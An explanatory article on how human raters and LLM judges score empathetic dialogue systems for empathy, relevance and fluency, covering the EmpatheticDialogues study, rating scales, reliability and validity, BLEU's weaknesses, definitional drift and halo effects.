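# How crowd workers rate empathy, relevance and fluency in dialogue systems

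## What happens when crowd workers rate a dialogue system?

An empathetic dialogue system is a program meant to respond with understanding when someone describes an emotional experience, such as losing a job or winning a prize. To compare these systems, researchers usually ask crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform, to score the replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced these three ratings in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, along with EmpatheticDialogues, a public set of 24,850 crowd-written conversations about emotional situations. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of AI systems for emotional support, found no standard way of judging empathetic replies, but found that several research groups still ask people about the same three qualities.

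### One task, from start to finish

Suppose a woman named Dana is writing to such a system. "My landlord has sold the building and I have to be out by the end of the month," she begins. "I've lived here for eleven years." The system answers, "Oh no, eleven years! That must feel like losing a piece of your life." Dana writes back, "It does. My mum lived here with me until she died last spring." The system replies, "I'm so sorry. Those rooms must be full of memories of her." Dana writes, "I still haven't packed up her bedroom. I open the door and close it again." The system answers, "I'm sorry to hear that. Moving companies can often do the packing for you."

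Some weeks later a crowd worker, Tom, picks a rating task. After a page of instructions, he sees Dana's conversation with a box around the system's last message. Below it are three questions, which he answers on a scale from 1 to 5: does the message show understanding of Dana's feelings, does it fit the conversation, and is the language clear and correct? He gives fluency a 5 because the English is fine. Relevance gets a 4 because Dana mentioned packing and the system talks about packing. Empathy gets a 2 because the message addresses the practical side of packing and not Dana's feelings. Tom then moves on to another conversation.

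Each message from the system is a *response*, and the earlier messages that Tom sees with it are the *dialogue context*. He needs the context to judge the response. For example, one of Rashkin and colleagues' models produced the response "I'm glad to hear that", which is a good sentence on its own, but the other person had just described someone coming to their door with a gun. Tom made a single-response rating because he scored one response in its context. If he had instead given one score to all three of the system's messages together, a whole-dialogue rating, the score would probably have been higher, since the first two responses are much better than the third.

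Empathy, relevance and fluency are *constructs*, the qualities that the researchers want to measure. Tom scores them indirectly by rating an *item*, a single question or statement on his screen that the researchers hope captures the construct. For empathy, Rashkin and colleagues asked whether the responses "show understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience". Other groups have worded their items differently, and sometimes the same construct has several names. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*, cite three papers that asked whether a response was fluent and natural. One called this quality fluency, another readability and the third grammaticality.

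The row of numbers is a *five-point scale*, which many papers call a Likert scale. The words attached to its points are *anchors*. In the original task 1 meant "not at all", 3 "somewhat" and 5 "very much", while 2 and 4 had no anchors, so Tom's 2 for empathy means whatever he thinks lies between "not at all" and "somewhat". *Text Generation* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, found that scales of this general type (some with 7 or 9 points) were the most common method of human rating. The review also notes that a bare rating comes without a reason and doesn't mark the part of the text that caused it. A researcher who sees only Tom's 2 can't tell that he objected to the second sentence.

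Rashkin and colleagues found their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the standard place to recruit them. Pay there was often poor. Krista Pawloski, who began working on the site in 2008, recalls in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* that clients could refuse to pay for finished work and face no consequences. Amazon closed the site permanently on September 30, 2026, so nobody can now repeat the old studies with the same pool of workers.

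Prolific, a rival platform that many researchers use today, has stricter rules. It requires a reward of at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. The researcher estimates how long the task will take and sets a fixed sum, so at the recommended rate Tom gets $2 for a task estimated at ten minutes, whether he needs six minutes or fifteen. The faster he clicks, the better his hourly wage. He gets the money once the researcher approves his work, which happens automatically after 21 days if the researcher does nothing. A researcher may reject a submission for certain reasons, such as impossibly fast answers or a failed attention check (a question meant only to catch people who aren't reading). Prolific cites a controlled study, run on its own site and on Mechanical Turk, in which higher pay improved the data and extra warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific earns fees from such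 studies, so it has some interest in that finding, but the finding is plausible.

### Picking the better of two

The researcher could instead show Tom Dana's last message with two possible responses and ask him to pick the one that shows more understanding. One is the response about moving companies, and the other, from a second system, is "No wonder. Packing her things means saying goodbye all over again." This is a *pairwise comparison*, also known as an A/B test, and Tom doesn't have to decide what a score of 2 means. *EmoStance* (2026), a paper on steering the emotional tone of a system's replies, uses the method in its usual form. The rater sees one context, one question and two replies without the names of the systems behind them, and the researchers count wins, losses and neutral verdicts.

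Comparing two responses doesn't show how good either one is, because one can win even when both are bad. Some researchers therefore collect scores first and work out the comparisons afterwards. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), three to five people separately scored each response from 1 to 5 for empathy, and the researchers compared the median (middle) scores to decide which response in a pair was more empathetic.

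### Would the score come out the same, and is it a score for empathy?

A number on a screen looks like a measurement, and there are two quite separate ways in which it can fail to be one.

The first concerns *reliability*, whether the same response would get the same score again. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to planning and reporting evaluations of systems that people work with, includes under reliability whether results hold steady over time and whether different versions of the same test agree. Suppose Tom is in a bad mood when he scores Dana's conversation, and he gives the moving-company response a 2 for empathy. The following week he is in a better mood, and when the same response turns up in another batch, he gives it a 4 on the same item. Mehri and colleagues report that the team that won the third Alexa Prize Socialbot Challenge, a contest for conversational systems, noticed the same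 person's scores shifting with mood. Different people also disagree about the same utterance, often by more than chance would explain.

Errors of this kind are partly random. If raters like Tom are too generous about as often as they are too harsh, averaging over enough of them cancels much of the noise. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to score responses from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, 100 from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. When they split the raters at random into two groups, the correlation between the groups' scores was about 0.95, where 1 would mean that both groups put the responses in the same order. That is impressive, though the set-up helped. The researchers had already dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the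 others, and every conversation came with one response drawn at random from elsewhere in the data, which is easy for everyone to give a low score.

The other requirement is *validity*, meaning the score must measure the quality it is named after. Suppose a second worker, Priya, gives the moving-company response a 4 for empathy because it apologised and offered something useful. She has rated its politeness or helpfulness, not its empathy. Her rating is reliable, because she would give the same 4 next week, but it isn't valid. Averaging in a hundred more raters who think like Priya wouldn't help, because it would only measure politeness or helpfulness more precisely.

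This difference between random and systematic errors comes from measurement theory, which has roots in psychology, education and political science. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) describes several ways to check validity that researchers have drawn from this theory. The weakest is face validity, which requires only that the scores look plausible, and Priya's 4 would easily pass. Content validity is more demanding and requires the test to cover every relevant side of the construct. Convergent validity, also more demanding, requires the test's scores to go up and down with other measures of the same thing.

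In *Sympatheia* (2026), a study of a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotions, 20 people on Prolific rated single responses from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user's feelings. Under the instructions, kindness, politeness or general helpfulness alone didn't earn a high score; the response had to acknowledge how the user felt and adjust its tone and content to that. These instructions are sensible, but they can't by themselves guarantee that people follow them.

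### Why not let a program count the words?

Because of raters' moods and polite misreadings, a researcher might prefer a formula such as BLEU, which was introduced in 2002 for machine translation. BLEU measures how many words and short runs of words a system's text shares with a reference answer that a person wrote. It is cheap and fast, and it is more reliable than any crowd worker because it gives the same text the same score every time.

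Validity is where it breaks down, and Dana's conversation is enough to see why. Say the reference answer to her last message is "I'm sorry to hear that. It must be so hard to open that door." The moving-company response has 14 words, and 5 of them (the stock apology at the start) also occur in the reference. Of its 13 pairs of neighbouring words, 4 occur there; of its 12 runs of three, 3 do; of its 11 runs of four, 2 do. BLEU multiplies these four fractions, takes the fourth root, and applies a penalty *b* if the response is shorter than the reference. Here the lengths are equal, so *b* is 1:

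BLEU-4 = *b* × (5/14 × 4/13 × 3/12 × 2/11)^(1/4) ≈ 0.27

The other response, "No wonder. Packing her things means saying goodbye all over again," scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, though most people would surely say it shows a better understanding of Dana.

The example is invented and a little unfair, because BLEU works best over a whole set of texts, ideally with several references for each. But the difficulty is general. A French sentence has a limited number of good English translations, while a remark in conversation has a huge number of good replies, which may have nothing in common. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone suggests going to a movie. The real reply declines and proposes something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are acceptable, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0. Collecting more references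 helps somewhat, but Mehri and colleagues point out that nobody can gather enough to cover all the acceptable answers.

Liu and colleagues also measured how well automatic measures correlated with the volunteers' scores. On the Twitter conversations, the correlation for BLEU-4 was 0.14. The best word-overlap measure, a version of BLEU that looks only at single words and pairs, reached 0.39. On the Ubuntu chats, they could not distinguish any automatic measure's correlation from zero. Only four responses in the study had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth.

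Automatic metrics can even correlate negatively with human ratings. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) compared whole systems and found a correlation of −0.88 between BLEU-4 and human scores, so the systems that people preferred tended to get lower BLEU scores. The exact figure should be treated with caution because a correlation across systems rests on far fewer points than one across responses, but a metric that may rank systems in reverse is not much use for choosing between them. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), which reviews automatic measures for several kinds of text, reports that studies have often found either no correlation with human judgement or inconsistent ones. Papers on empathetic dialogue still report BLEU scores. *EmoStance* does, but treats them as diagnostic and not as a substitute for human preference.

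Researchers have since begun using LLM judges, large language models prompted to do a crowd worker's job without a reference answer. The prompt in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) gives the model a situation, a dialogue context and two responses, and asks it to choose the better one, or declare a tie, for empathy, relevance and three other qualities. It also warns the model not to assume that there is only one correct response. This avoids BLEU's flaw of penalizing good responses that differ from the reference, but *Neither Valid nor Reliable* questions whether researchers have done enough to establish that LLM judges' verdicts are valid. To check an LLM judge's verdicts on empathy, researchers need something to compare them with. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* used human ratings from 1 to 5, and found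 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of the automatic evaluators.

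## How did earlier studies put the three questions to crowd workers?

Raamkumar and Yang (2022) reviewed the field in *Empathetic Conversational Systems* and found 37 studies with test results of some kind. In 26 of them, people rated the systems, most often for empathy, relevance and fluency.

Researchers disagree about what the raters scored. Raamkumar and Loh (2024), in *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, wrote that crowd workers evaluated the entire dialogue, while others say they usually rated a single exchange. The difference affects the scores, since one weak response counts for less in a rating of the whole dialogue.

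### The original task

Rashkin and colleagues tested whether training on EmpatheticDialogues makes a system's replies more understanding. In each conversation in that collection, one crowd worker (the Speaker) describes a time when they felt a strong emotion, and another (the Listener) responds. The researchers held out 2,547 conversations for testing. A model received the messages up to some point in a conversation and had to supply the Listener's next one. It didn't get the emotion word that had prompted the story, such as "proud" or "afraid", because the human Listener hadn't seen it either.

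Crowd workers on Mechanical Turk then scored the replies. In the version of the paper that appeared in 2019, 221 workers in the United States took part. Each worker got a set of ten examples, and each example in the set came from a different model, which the researchers chose at random. Every model collected at least 100 ratings. In slightly shortened form, the items were:

- Empathy: did the responses show understanding of the Speaker's feelings?
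- Relevance: did the responses suit the conversation, and did they stay on topic?
- Fluency: were the responses understandable, and was the language accurate?

The earlier studies all used the same five-point scale, with labels only at 1, 3 and 5. The relevance and fluency items each contain two questions but allow only one rating.

The results cover 42 versions of the models, plus the replies that the human Listeners wrote. At 100 ratings each, that makes at least 4,300 ratings, or about 19 per worker, so an average worker did roughly two sets. The work may have been spread much less evenly, though. When the same researchers collected the conversations, the median worker contributed to 8 and the average was 61, which means that a few people did a great deal. If the same was true of the rating task, the scores depend heavily on the tastes of a small group.

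Mixing the models within a set was sensible because it spread a harsh worker's low scores across ten models and kept workers from working out which system the researchers favoured. The drawback of the random draw is that different models were scored on different stories. One model might get more easy stories, such as a promotion that needs only congratulations, and another might get more deaths and divorces. With 100 ratings per model, most of this should even out, but researchers could avoid the added noise by giving every model the same stories.

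Rashkin and colleagues also ran a pairwise comparison with 337 American workers. Each worker saw the dialogue context and two responses in random order, and could choose either one, both equally, or neither. Each pair of models got at least 50 judgements. This question was broader than the empathy item, since workers only had to pick the better response.

### What the scores looked like

The study tested generative models, which write a reply word by word, and retrieval models, which pick one from a large store of replies written by people. All the models first learned from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations, and some then had further training on EmpatheticDialogues. The table shows some of the average scores.

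| Where the reply came from | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model, Reddit training only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Retrieval model, Reddit training only, choosing among Reddit comments | 2.82 | 3.03 | 4.14 |
| Generative model, further training on EmpatheticDialogues | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Retrieval model, Reddit training only, choosing among EmpatheticDialogues replies | 3.45 | 3.55 | 4.47 |
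| Retrieval model, further training, choosing among EmpatheticDialogues replies | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.37 |
| Retrieval model built on Google's BERT, further training, with five guesses at the emotion added to the text | 4.08 | 4.10 | 4.67 |
| Human Listeners | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

The weakest model scored 2.31 for empathy, between "not at all" and "somewhat". The human replies scored 4.19, just above 4, which had no label on the scale. Training on EmpatheticDialogues helped the models.

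Some of the gain came from the replies the model could choose from rather than from training. The retrieval model trained only on Reddit scored 2.82 for empathy when it chose among Reddit comments and 3.45 when it chose among EmpatheticDialogues replies. Crowd workers had written those replies under instructions to be empathetic, so almost any of them would sound kind. A model that had further training but still had to choose from Reddit comments did no better, scoring only 2.51.

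Models had much less room to improve on fluency. The worst model scored 3.89 and the humans 4.68, a gap of 0.79, compared with gaps of 1.88 for empathy and 2.34 for relevance. The best retrieval model matched the humans on fluency because people had written its sentences.

Most of the averages have a standard error of about 0.1, which is roughly how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the task with new ratings. For the weakest model's empathy score, it is 0.12. The standard error is the spread of the individual ratings divided by the square root of their number, so with 100 ratings the spread is about 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 points. That is wide for a scale from 1 to 5, so a model with an average of 2.31 must have received plenty of 1s and a fair number of 4s.

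There is some evidence that the averages were stable, at least for good replies. In the first draft of the paper, *I Know the Feeling* (2018), 217 workers did the rating, and the human replies averaged 4.19, 4.48 and 4.67. In the 2019 version, the averages were 4.19, 4.55 and 4.68. The numbers of workers and the standard errors differ between the two versions, so these were probably fresh ratings, collected a few months apart.

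The draft also contains pairwise comparisons, which make the differences between systems look much larger than the ratings do. In the draft's ratings, human replies scored 4.19 for empathy and the weakest generative model scored 2.26. When workers saw the two side by side, they chose the human reply 53 times for every time they chose the model's. Against one of the strongest retrieval models, which scored 3.80 for empathy, the ratio was about 3 to 1, so a gap of about 0.4 on the five-point scale went with a clear preference.

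The human score isn't necessarily the best possible, because the Listeners were crowd workers chatting with a stranger for pay. In one EmpatheticDialogues conversation, the Speaker writes happily about a favourite meal, and the Listener's two replies are "nice" and "really?". Raamkumar and Loh had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, mark whether replies to conversations from the collection showed behaviours such as consolation or taking the other person's perspective. GPT-3.5's own replies ranked first, closely followed by those of Vicuna, another large language model, then the human replies, and finally those of four older empathetic systems. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and an unreliable judge of its own replies, but a bias towards its own work wouldn't explain why it ranked Vicuna above the humans.

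### One response or the whole dialogue?

The plural "the responses" in all three items may have started the idea that workers scored whole dialogues. In the 2018 draft, which is much clearer, Rashkin and colleagues explain that a worker saw one example from one randomly selected model and had to "rate that single response". The 2019 version put ten examples into a set, but each came from a different model, so the worker still judged each model on only one message.

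The way the models produced their replies leads to the same conclusion. In this study, each model supplied one message in a dialogue that two people had finished long before. The earlier Listener messages were human, so there was only one system response to score.

The plural "responses" could still have distorted the scores a little. Suppose a human Listener wrote the first two responses to Dana and the system wrote only the third. If Tom takes the question "did the responses show understanding" to mean all three and gives a 4, the system gets credit for the human's sympathy. Nobody knows how many workers read the question this way, but if many did, weak models would have gained the most, and the real gap between them and the human replies would be wider than the table shows.

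Raamkumar and Loh support their version with the 2022 review, which Raamkumar wrote with Yang. But in the passage on human ratings, Raamkumar and Yang quote the three questions without specifying whether people scored a response or a dialogue. In the A/B tests they describe, raters choose the best response for each test example. Raamkumar and Loh recommend scoring each response instead of the whole dialogue, so they do seem to have believed that earlier studies scored whole dialogues, though it is possible they only worded their claim loosely, since workers had to read the dialogue to judge the reply. Their recommendation is reasonable, but workers in the original study were already scoring each response.

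In EmpatheticDialogues, rating a single reply and rating a whole conversation also differ less than the argument might suggest. Conversations average 4.3 messages, usually two from the Speaker and two from the Listener. A reply often has only one or three messages before it, and a score for the whole conversation would cover about two replies.

Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, studied longer conversations, a company's customer-service chats that averaged 41.4 messages. Raters scored one randomly chosen message per chat from 1 to 5 on four aspects of empathy, such as how well the customer would feel understood. The same raters also rated their satisfaction with the whole conversation, as if they had been the customer. Chats of this length need separate ratings for single messages and the whole conversation.

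### How later studies changed the task

Human ratings mattered a great deal for later systems because automatic measures often failed to show an improvement. MoEL (Mixture of Empathetic Listeners), for example, combines the outputs of several response generators, each for a different emotion. Raamkumar and Yang report that it did no better than its rivals on automatic measures but scored higher with human raters. Another system, MIME, makes its replies mirror the user's emotion. Raamkumar and Yang list the MIME study among the five that ran A/B tests.

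MoEL and MIME soon became the usual systems for comparison. *EmpHi*, a 2022 paper about giving systems more human-like intentions, compared its own model with both of them and with a third older system. Annotators used single-response rating, marking each system's replies to 100 randomly chosen dialogues from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency. All four systems answered the same dialogues, so none had easier stories than the others. However, 100 dialogues is a small sample for a collection with 32 emotions, only about three for each.

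*CAB* (2023), which describes a system that combines thinking, feeling and behaviour in its replies, also took 100 random dialogues and had annotators score the generated responses from 1 to 5 for empathy, relevance and fluency. CAB is one of the four older systems that Raamkumar and Loh tested, so they were familiar with a study that had asked people to score responses.

These papers kept the names of the qualities but changed their definitions, so their scores are not quite comparable. In *EmpHi*, empathy means that the listener "understands and shares the speaker's feeling" and can imagine being in the speaker's situation, whereas the original item covered only understanding. Under the newer wording, a rater could accept that "Those rooms must be full of memories of her" shows understanding of Dana and still take off a point because it doesn't suggest shared sadness. For fluency, Rashkin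 and colleagues asked whether the worker could understand the responses and whether the language seemed accurate, while *EmpHi* and *CAB* ask about grammar and ease of reading.

*CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) differed most from the other studies because its questionnaire covered both single responses and whole conversations. Raters read conversations of three messages: an opening statement, the system's response, and a person's reply to that response. They scored relevance and fluency for the response alone. For empathy, they considered the whole conversation and decided whether the response sounded sympathetic and whether the speaker felt more sympathy because of it. The scale again ran from 1 to 5, but here 1 meant firm disagreement, 3 neutral and 5 undoubted approval.

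Jhan and colleagues sent the questionnaire to students at National Taiwan University instead of the usual crowd workers, and got 249 back. The students weren't native English speakers, so the researchers asked for their scores on English tests. Most had taken one, and those who had taken the TOEFL averaged 97 out of 120, which is good enough to follow short conversations like these.

Showing the speaker's reply makes sense because empathy depends partly on how a message is received, but the reply also gives the rater a strong hint. In one example, the speaker has had a job interview that they didn't feel ready for. The researchers' best system suggests that it may have gone better than they think, and the speaker replies, "Yeah, I think so. Thanks for the encouragement." The human Listener from the dataset sympathises and asks whether they got the job, and the speaker says that unfortunately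 they didn't. A rater who reads both conversations sees gratitude in one and disappointment in the other. Part of that difference comes from the responses being rated, and part from whoever wrote the speaker's reactions. Training had also rewarded the system for moving the speaker towards positive feelings, so it was well suited to an empathy question about the effect on the speaker.

This system outscored the human replies on all three questions, with 3.65 against 3.51 for empathy, 3.9 against 3.81 for relevance (which the results table calls "coherence") and 3.97 against 3.88 for fluency. Jhan and colleagues drew the human replies from EmpatheticDialogues, as Rashkin and colleagues had done, but their scores were 0.68, 0.74 and 0.80 lower than in the earlier study. Different examples, a different group of raters and new labels on the scale were enough to lower the scores by about three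 quarters of a point, which is as large as many of the differences between systems in the original study. A 3.65 from *CheerBots* therefore can't be compared with a 3.76 from Rashkin and colleagues to decide which system is more empathetic, because that requires scores from the same task and the same raters.

Rating one response in its context is still a common method, although the rater is now often an LLM judge. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), the judge receives the conversation so far and the supporter's latest message, and scores that message on one narrow question at a time. Some questions cover things a good reply does, such as showing understanding by paraphrasing what the person has said. Others cover faults such as unsolicited advice, on which the moving-company response would do badly.

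The prompt also contains three sample replies for each question, which experts had scored 1, 3 and 5. Rashkin and colleagues had labelled those points "not at all", "somewhat" and "very much". An example of a 3 gives a human or automated judge much more guidance than the word "somewhat". The prompt adds seven annotated examples of common mistakes with better alternatives, far more guidance than the workers in 2019 had from their three short items.

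### The scores inside EmpatheticDialogues

Whole-dialogue ratings on the three questions probably do exist in one place, the EmpatheticDialogues dataset itself. Each row holds one message, with columns for the emotion, the situation, the person who wrote it, and "selfeval". Hugging Face, a site where researchers download datasets, shows the first conversation on its *Dataset Card for "empathetic_dialogues"*. In that conversation, someone remembers watching fireworks with a best friend, and the selfeval entry is 5|5|5_2|2|5.

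That looks like two sets of three scores, one score per question. The entry also seems to belong to the whole conversation rather than to a single message. In another conversation on Hugging Face, about the embarrassment of getting up in the middle of a training session, the entry 5|5|5_5|3|4 appears beside one participant's message and again beside the other's answer. Scores for single messages probably wouldn't repeat like that.

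It is harder to tell who gave the scores. In *The meaning of 'self_eval'*, a discussion thread on the same site, jonsnow12a asked what the column meant. Another user guessed that the speaker and the listener had done the scoring, but didn't know the scale. A third linked to an explanation on GitHub by one of the dataset's creators, warning that it wasn't very complete.

Xu and Jiang describe the dialogues as "rated by participants for empathy, relevance, and fluency", which fits the guess, but the phrase could also refer to the workers who scored the models. They also aren't an ideal source on this point, because they write that Rashkin and colleagues measured empathy with BLEU, when the main test of empathy was human ratings.

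The way Rashkin and colleagues collected the conversations makes the guess more likely. They paired up workers for two short chats. One worker told a story while the other listened, and they swapped roles for the second chat. Each conversation therefore had two participants who could have scored it when it ended, which would explain the two sets.

If that is right, the participants were *first-party judges*, people who rate a conversation they took part in. Tom, who only read Dana's conversation afterwards, is a *third-party judge*. The selfeval scores would also be ratings of whole dialogues, but between two people rather than with a system.

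It isn't clear whether each participant scored the whole conversation or only the other person's part in it. The column name even suggests that they scored themselves, though it would be odd to ask a Speaker how much empathy they had shown while telling their own story. It also isn't clear which set of scores belongs to the Speaker. If the numbers follow the usual order of the questions and both people scored the same thing, one gave the fireworks conversation a 5 for empathy and the other gave it a 2, while both gave it a 5 for fluency.

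With two sets of scores for each of the 24,850 conversations, the column would hold 49,700 sets, more than eleven times the roughly 4,300 from the task in which workers rated the models. But some entries on Hugging Face are damaged. Two complete sets take up 11 characters, and the entries range from 3 to 149, so anyone using the scores has to remove the broken ones first.

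## Do empathy, relevance and fluency measure three different things?

Empathy, relevance and fluency are different qualities, since a reply can be fluent but irrelevant, or relevant but cold. Their scores are harder to separate. In the 2019 study by Rashkin and colleagues, systems that scored well on one nearly always scored well on the other two, so the three scores together may give little more information than one.

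### Feeling, understanding and helping

Psychologists use "empathy" for at least two processes. In emotional empathy, someone reacts to another person's state, for instance by feeling sad because a friend is sad. In cognitive empathy, they work out what the other person is thinking and feeling, often by imagining the situation from that person's side. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) use this distinction to argue that language technology researchers mostly neglect the cognitive part. They also describe compassion, a form of emotional empathy that includes a wish to protect or care for someone who is suffering.

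Dana's last message was about opening the door of her late mother's bedroom and closing it again. Suppose three systems answer her:

- "Oh, Dana. Reading that made me want to cry."
- "While you leave the room alone, it's still hers."
- "Moving companies can often do the packing for you."

The reply about crying shares her sadness, but it would fit almost any sad story and shows no understanding of why she can't go in. The reply about the room gives a reason but expresses no sadness and offers no help. The moving-company reply, shown here without its apology, offers practical help but expresses no sadness and gives no reason.

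In 2019, Rashkin and colleagues asked workers whether the responses showed understanding, so the reply about the room ought to get the highest score. But they labelled the question "Empathy/Sympathy", and sympathy usually means sorrow or concern for someone. A worker who went by the label could reasonably prefer the reply about crying. Even Priya, who gave the moving-company response a 4 because it was useful, could be justified if empathy includes the wish to help.

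It is also awkward to expect a program to share a feeling. Dana may know that the program never wanted to cry, and the line could put her off. Understanding raises a similar problem, since a rater who thinks programs understand nothing could give every reply a 1. The 2019 wording helps a little, because a reply can *show* understanding whatever the rater believes about the program.

Lahnala and colleagues sorted 48 papers by how they defined and measured empathy. Eight gave no definition, ten left the reader to infer one, and another ten were vague or confused empathy with related ideas such as sympathy. Nineteen papers measured only emotional empathy, with a single label or rating, and eight used several items that covered both emotional and cognitive empathy. Even papers that defined empathy carefully often rated only emotion. The sample came mostly from one archive of computational linguistics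 papers, so the counts may not hold for other fields.

### Two questions, one answer

The relevance item in 2019 asked both whether the responses seemed appropriate and whether they were on-topic. Survey researchers call this a *double-barrelled item*.

Tom gave the moving-company response a 4 for relevance because Dana had mentioned packing. Another worker, judging whether it was an appropriate thing to say to her, might give it a 2. The average would be 3, "somewhat", which is neither worker's opinion. A response can also be appropriate but off topic. "We can talk about something else for a bit, if you like" changes the subject on purpose, and it may be just what Dana needs.

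*EmoStance* notes that an on-topic reply can still be detached, too cheerful, intrusive or preachy. A rating question about topic alone wouldn't detect these problems.

Fluency has the same fault, since the item asked about both understanding and accuracy. Anyone can understand "I so sorry, that room must holding many memory", but the language isn't accurate. "The closing of her door packs what it opens" is grammatical and means nothing. The two qualities usually go together, and many researchers rely on that. *E-CORE* (2023), which describes an empathetic dialogue system, gave its raters written definitions for every point on the fluency scale. A 5 was for replies that were human-like, grammatical and very easy to understand, and a 1 for replies that had many errors and were hard to understand. The sentence about the closing door has no place on that scale. (The 2 and the 4 were for raters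 who couldn't decide between the points on either side.)

The word "fluency" has never had a settled meaning either. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a paper on judging written explanations, found that researchers measuring fluency in machine translation almost never gave raters a proper definition, so raters had to go by intuition. The paper's own rubric left fluency out because the usual definitions overlapped with grammar and conciseness. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) collected definitions from dictionaries, teaching materials and chatbot papers. They ranged from ease of expression to how likely it was that a person had written the response, and according to one source, a fluent speaker doesn't necessarily speak grammatically.

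Whether raters are asked if a reply sounds human or if it is accurate matters for replies to someone like Dana. A friend might write, "Oh Dana. I don't, I don't even know what to say. Her room." That reply would score well for sounding human and badly for accuracy, and it could easily be the most empathetic one she gets.

This kind of confusion is common in the evaluation of machine-written text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a study of 165 papers. Across these papers, raters had scored text on 204 differently described qualities, which the study reduced to 71.

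The empathy item contained only one question, so it wasn't double-barrelled in the strict sense, though its label had two barrels.

### How the definitions drifted

*MoEL* (2019), the paper that introduced the MoEL system, kept the original questions almost word for word, including the word "Sympathy". Later papers changed them, some substantially.

*Emily* (2021), about a chatbot of that name, even kept the original scale labels, but its empathy item was about whether the system could perceive the user's emotional state and then bring out positive emotions. Under that definition, the reply about Dana's room should lose points because it is unlikely to cheer her up, while a brisk "New home, new start!" might gain some.

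*EmpHi* asked for shared feeling as well as understanding. *CAB* defined empathy as understanding the user's emotion and experience. This is broader than the original definition because a reply can get the experience right and the emotion wrong. A system that tells Dana "So you have to leave by the end of the month and the packing isn't done" has understood her situation quite well.

Other definitions require a reply to convey appropriate emotions as well as an understanding of the person's situation and feelings, which makes the empathy item double-barrelled too. Still others require only that the emotion in a reply be appropriate. "I'm so sorry to hear that" meets that definition for almost any sad story. A good question may contain no emotion to judge. Lahnala and colleagues point to research in which empathetic listeners often answered sadness or anger with a question, such as "What was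 she like?", instead of mirroring the emotion.

The word "appropriate" has therefore moved from the definition of relevance, where it was in 2019, to some definitions of empathy. *EmpHi* asked whether the response was relevant to the context, *CAB* to the dialogue history, and *Emily* to the user's topics. These items are cleaner because each asks a single question. But an inappropriate reply on the right topic no longer loses points for relevance, and it loses points for empathy only if the researchers' definition of empathy includes appropriateness.

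It is unclear how much the new wording changed the scores. *Emily* and the 2019 study both had people rate the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues. The averages for empathy, relevance and fluency were 4.05, 4.51 and 4.76 in *Emily*, all within 0.15 of the 2019 figures, even though the two studies defined empathy very differently. Perhaps raters react mostly to the word "empathy" and pay little attention to the explanation under it. The match could also be luck, since different people rated different samples, and the human replies scored much lower in *CheerBots*.

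### Can raters keep the three apart?

The main results table in the 2019 paper has average scores for sixteen systems. Across them, the correlation is about 0.97 between empathy and relevance, 0.92 between empathy and fluency, and 0.89 between relevance and fluency, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. One very poor system can produce a high correlation, but the figure for empathy and relevance is still 0.97 without the weakest system.

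This could come from a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression of something influences the scores for its particular qualities. Suppose Tom is moved by "While you leave the room alone, it's still hers." He gives it a 5 for empathy and then, still pleased with it, gives it 5s for relevance and fluency without thinking much about either. The three scores agree because they all reflect how much he liked the response.

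Language models are also prone to halo effects. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding a line that said a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business plan shifted a model's verdicts by 12 to 13 percentage points. An LLM judge therefore isn't a neutral way to check people's ratings for halo effects.

The scores may also be correlated because some systems really were better at everything. Most of the stronger ones picked their replies from EmpatheticDialogues, where replies tend to be kind, on topic and in decent English. The three qualities also depend on one another, so even a rater immune to halo effects would give correlated scores. If someone says they had a gun pointed at them, the reply "I'm glad to hear that" doesn't fit the conversation, so it can't show understanding. A reply that nobody can follow will fail on all three questions.

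A high correlation alone can't decide between these explanations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay marking. Trained human raters' scores for different traits of an essay had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, but most of that was real, because good writers tend to be good at several things. To isolate the halo, the study removed the part of each score that a statistical model could predict and correlated what was left. The human raters then had almost no halo on one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07), and the highest value across both sets was 0.26. When the model also included the LLM judges, the same raters' values rose to between 0.36 and 0.59, so even a careful estimate of the halo depends heavily on the method.

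The size of the 0.97 is a clue in itself. Each average in the 2019 table has a standard error of roughly 0.12, and the systems' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.44. Random errors weaken a correlation. If the errors in the empathy and relevance scores had nothing to do with each other, then even a perfect relationship between the two qualities would typically show up as

1 − (0.12² / 0.44²) ≈ 0.93

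The actual figure is higher, which suggests that the errors were correlated. That is plausible, because the same worker scored each reply on all three questions. A harsh worker or an unlucky draw of difficult stories would lower all of a system's scores, even without a halo effect. With only sixteen systems, though, the gap between 0.93 and 0.97 could be due to chance.

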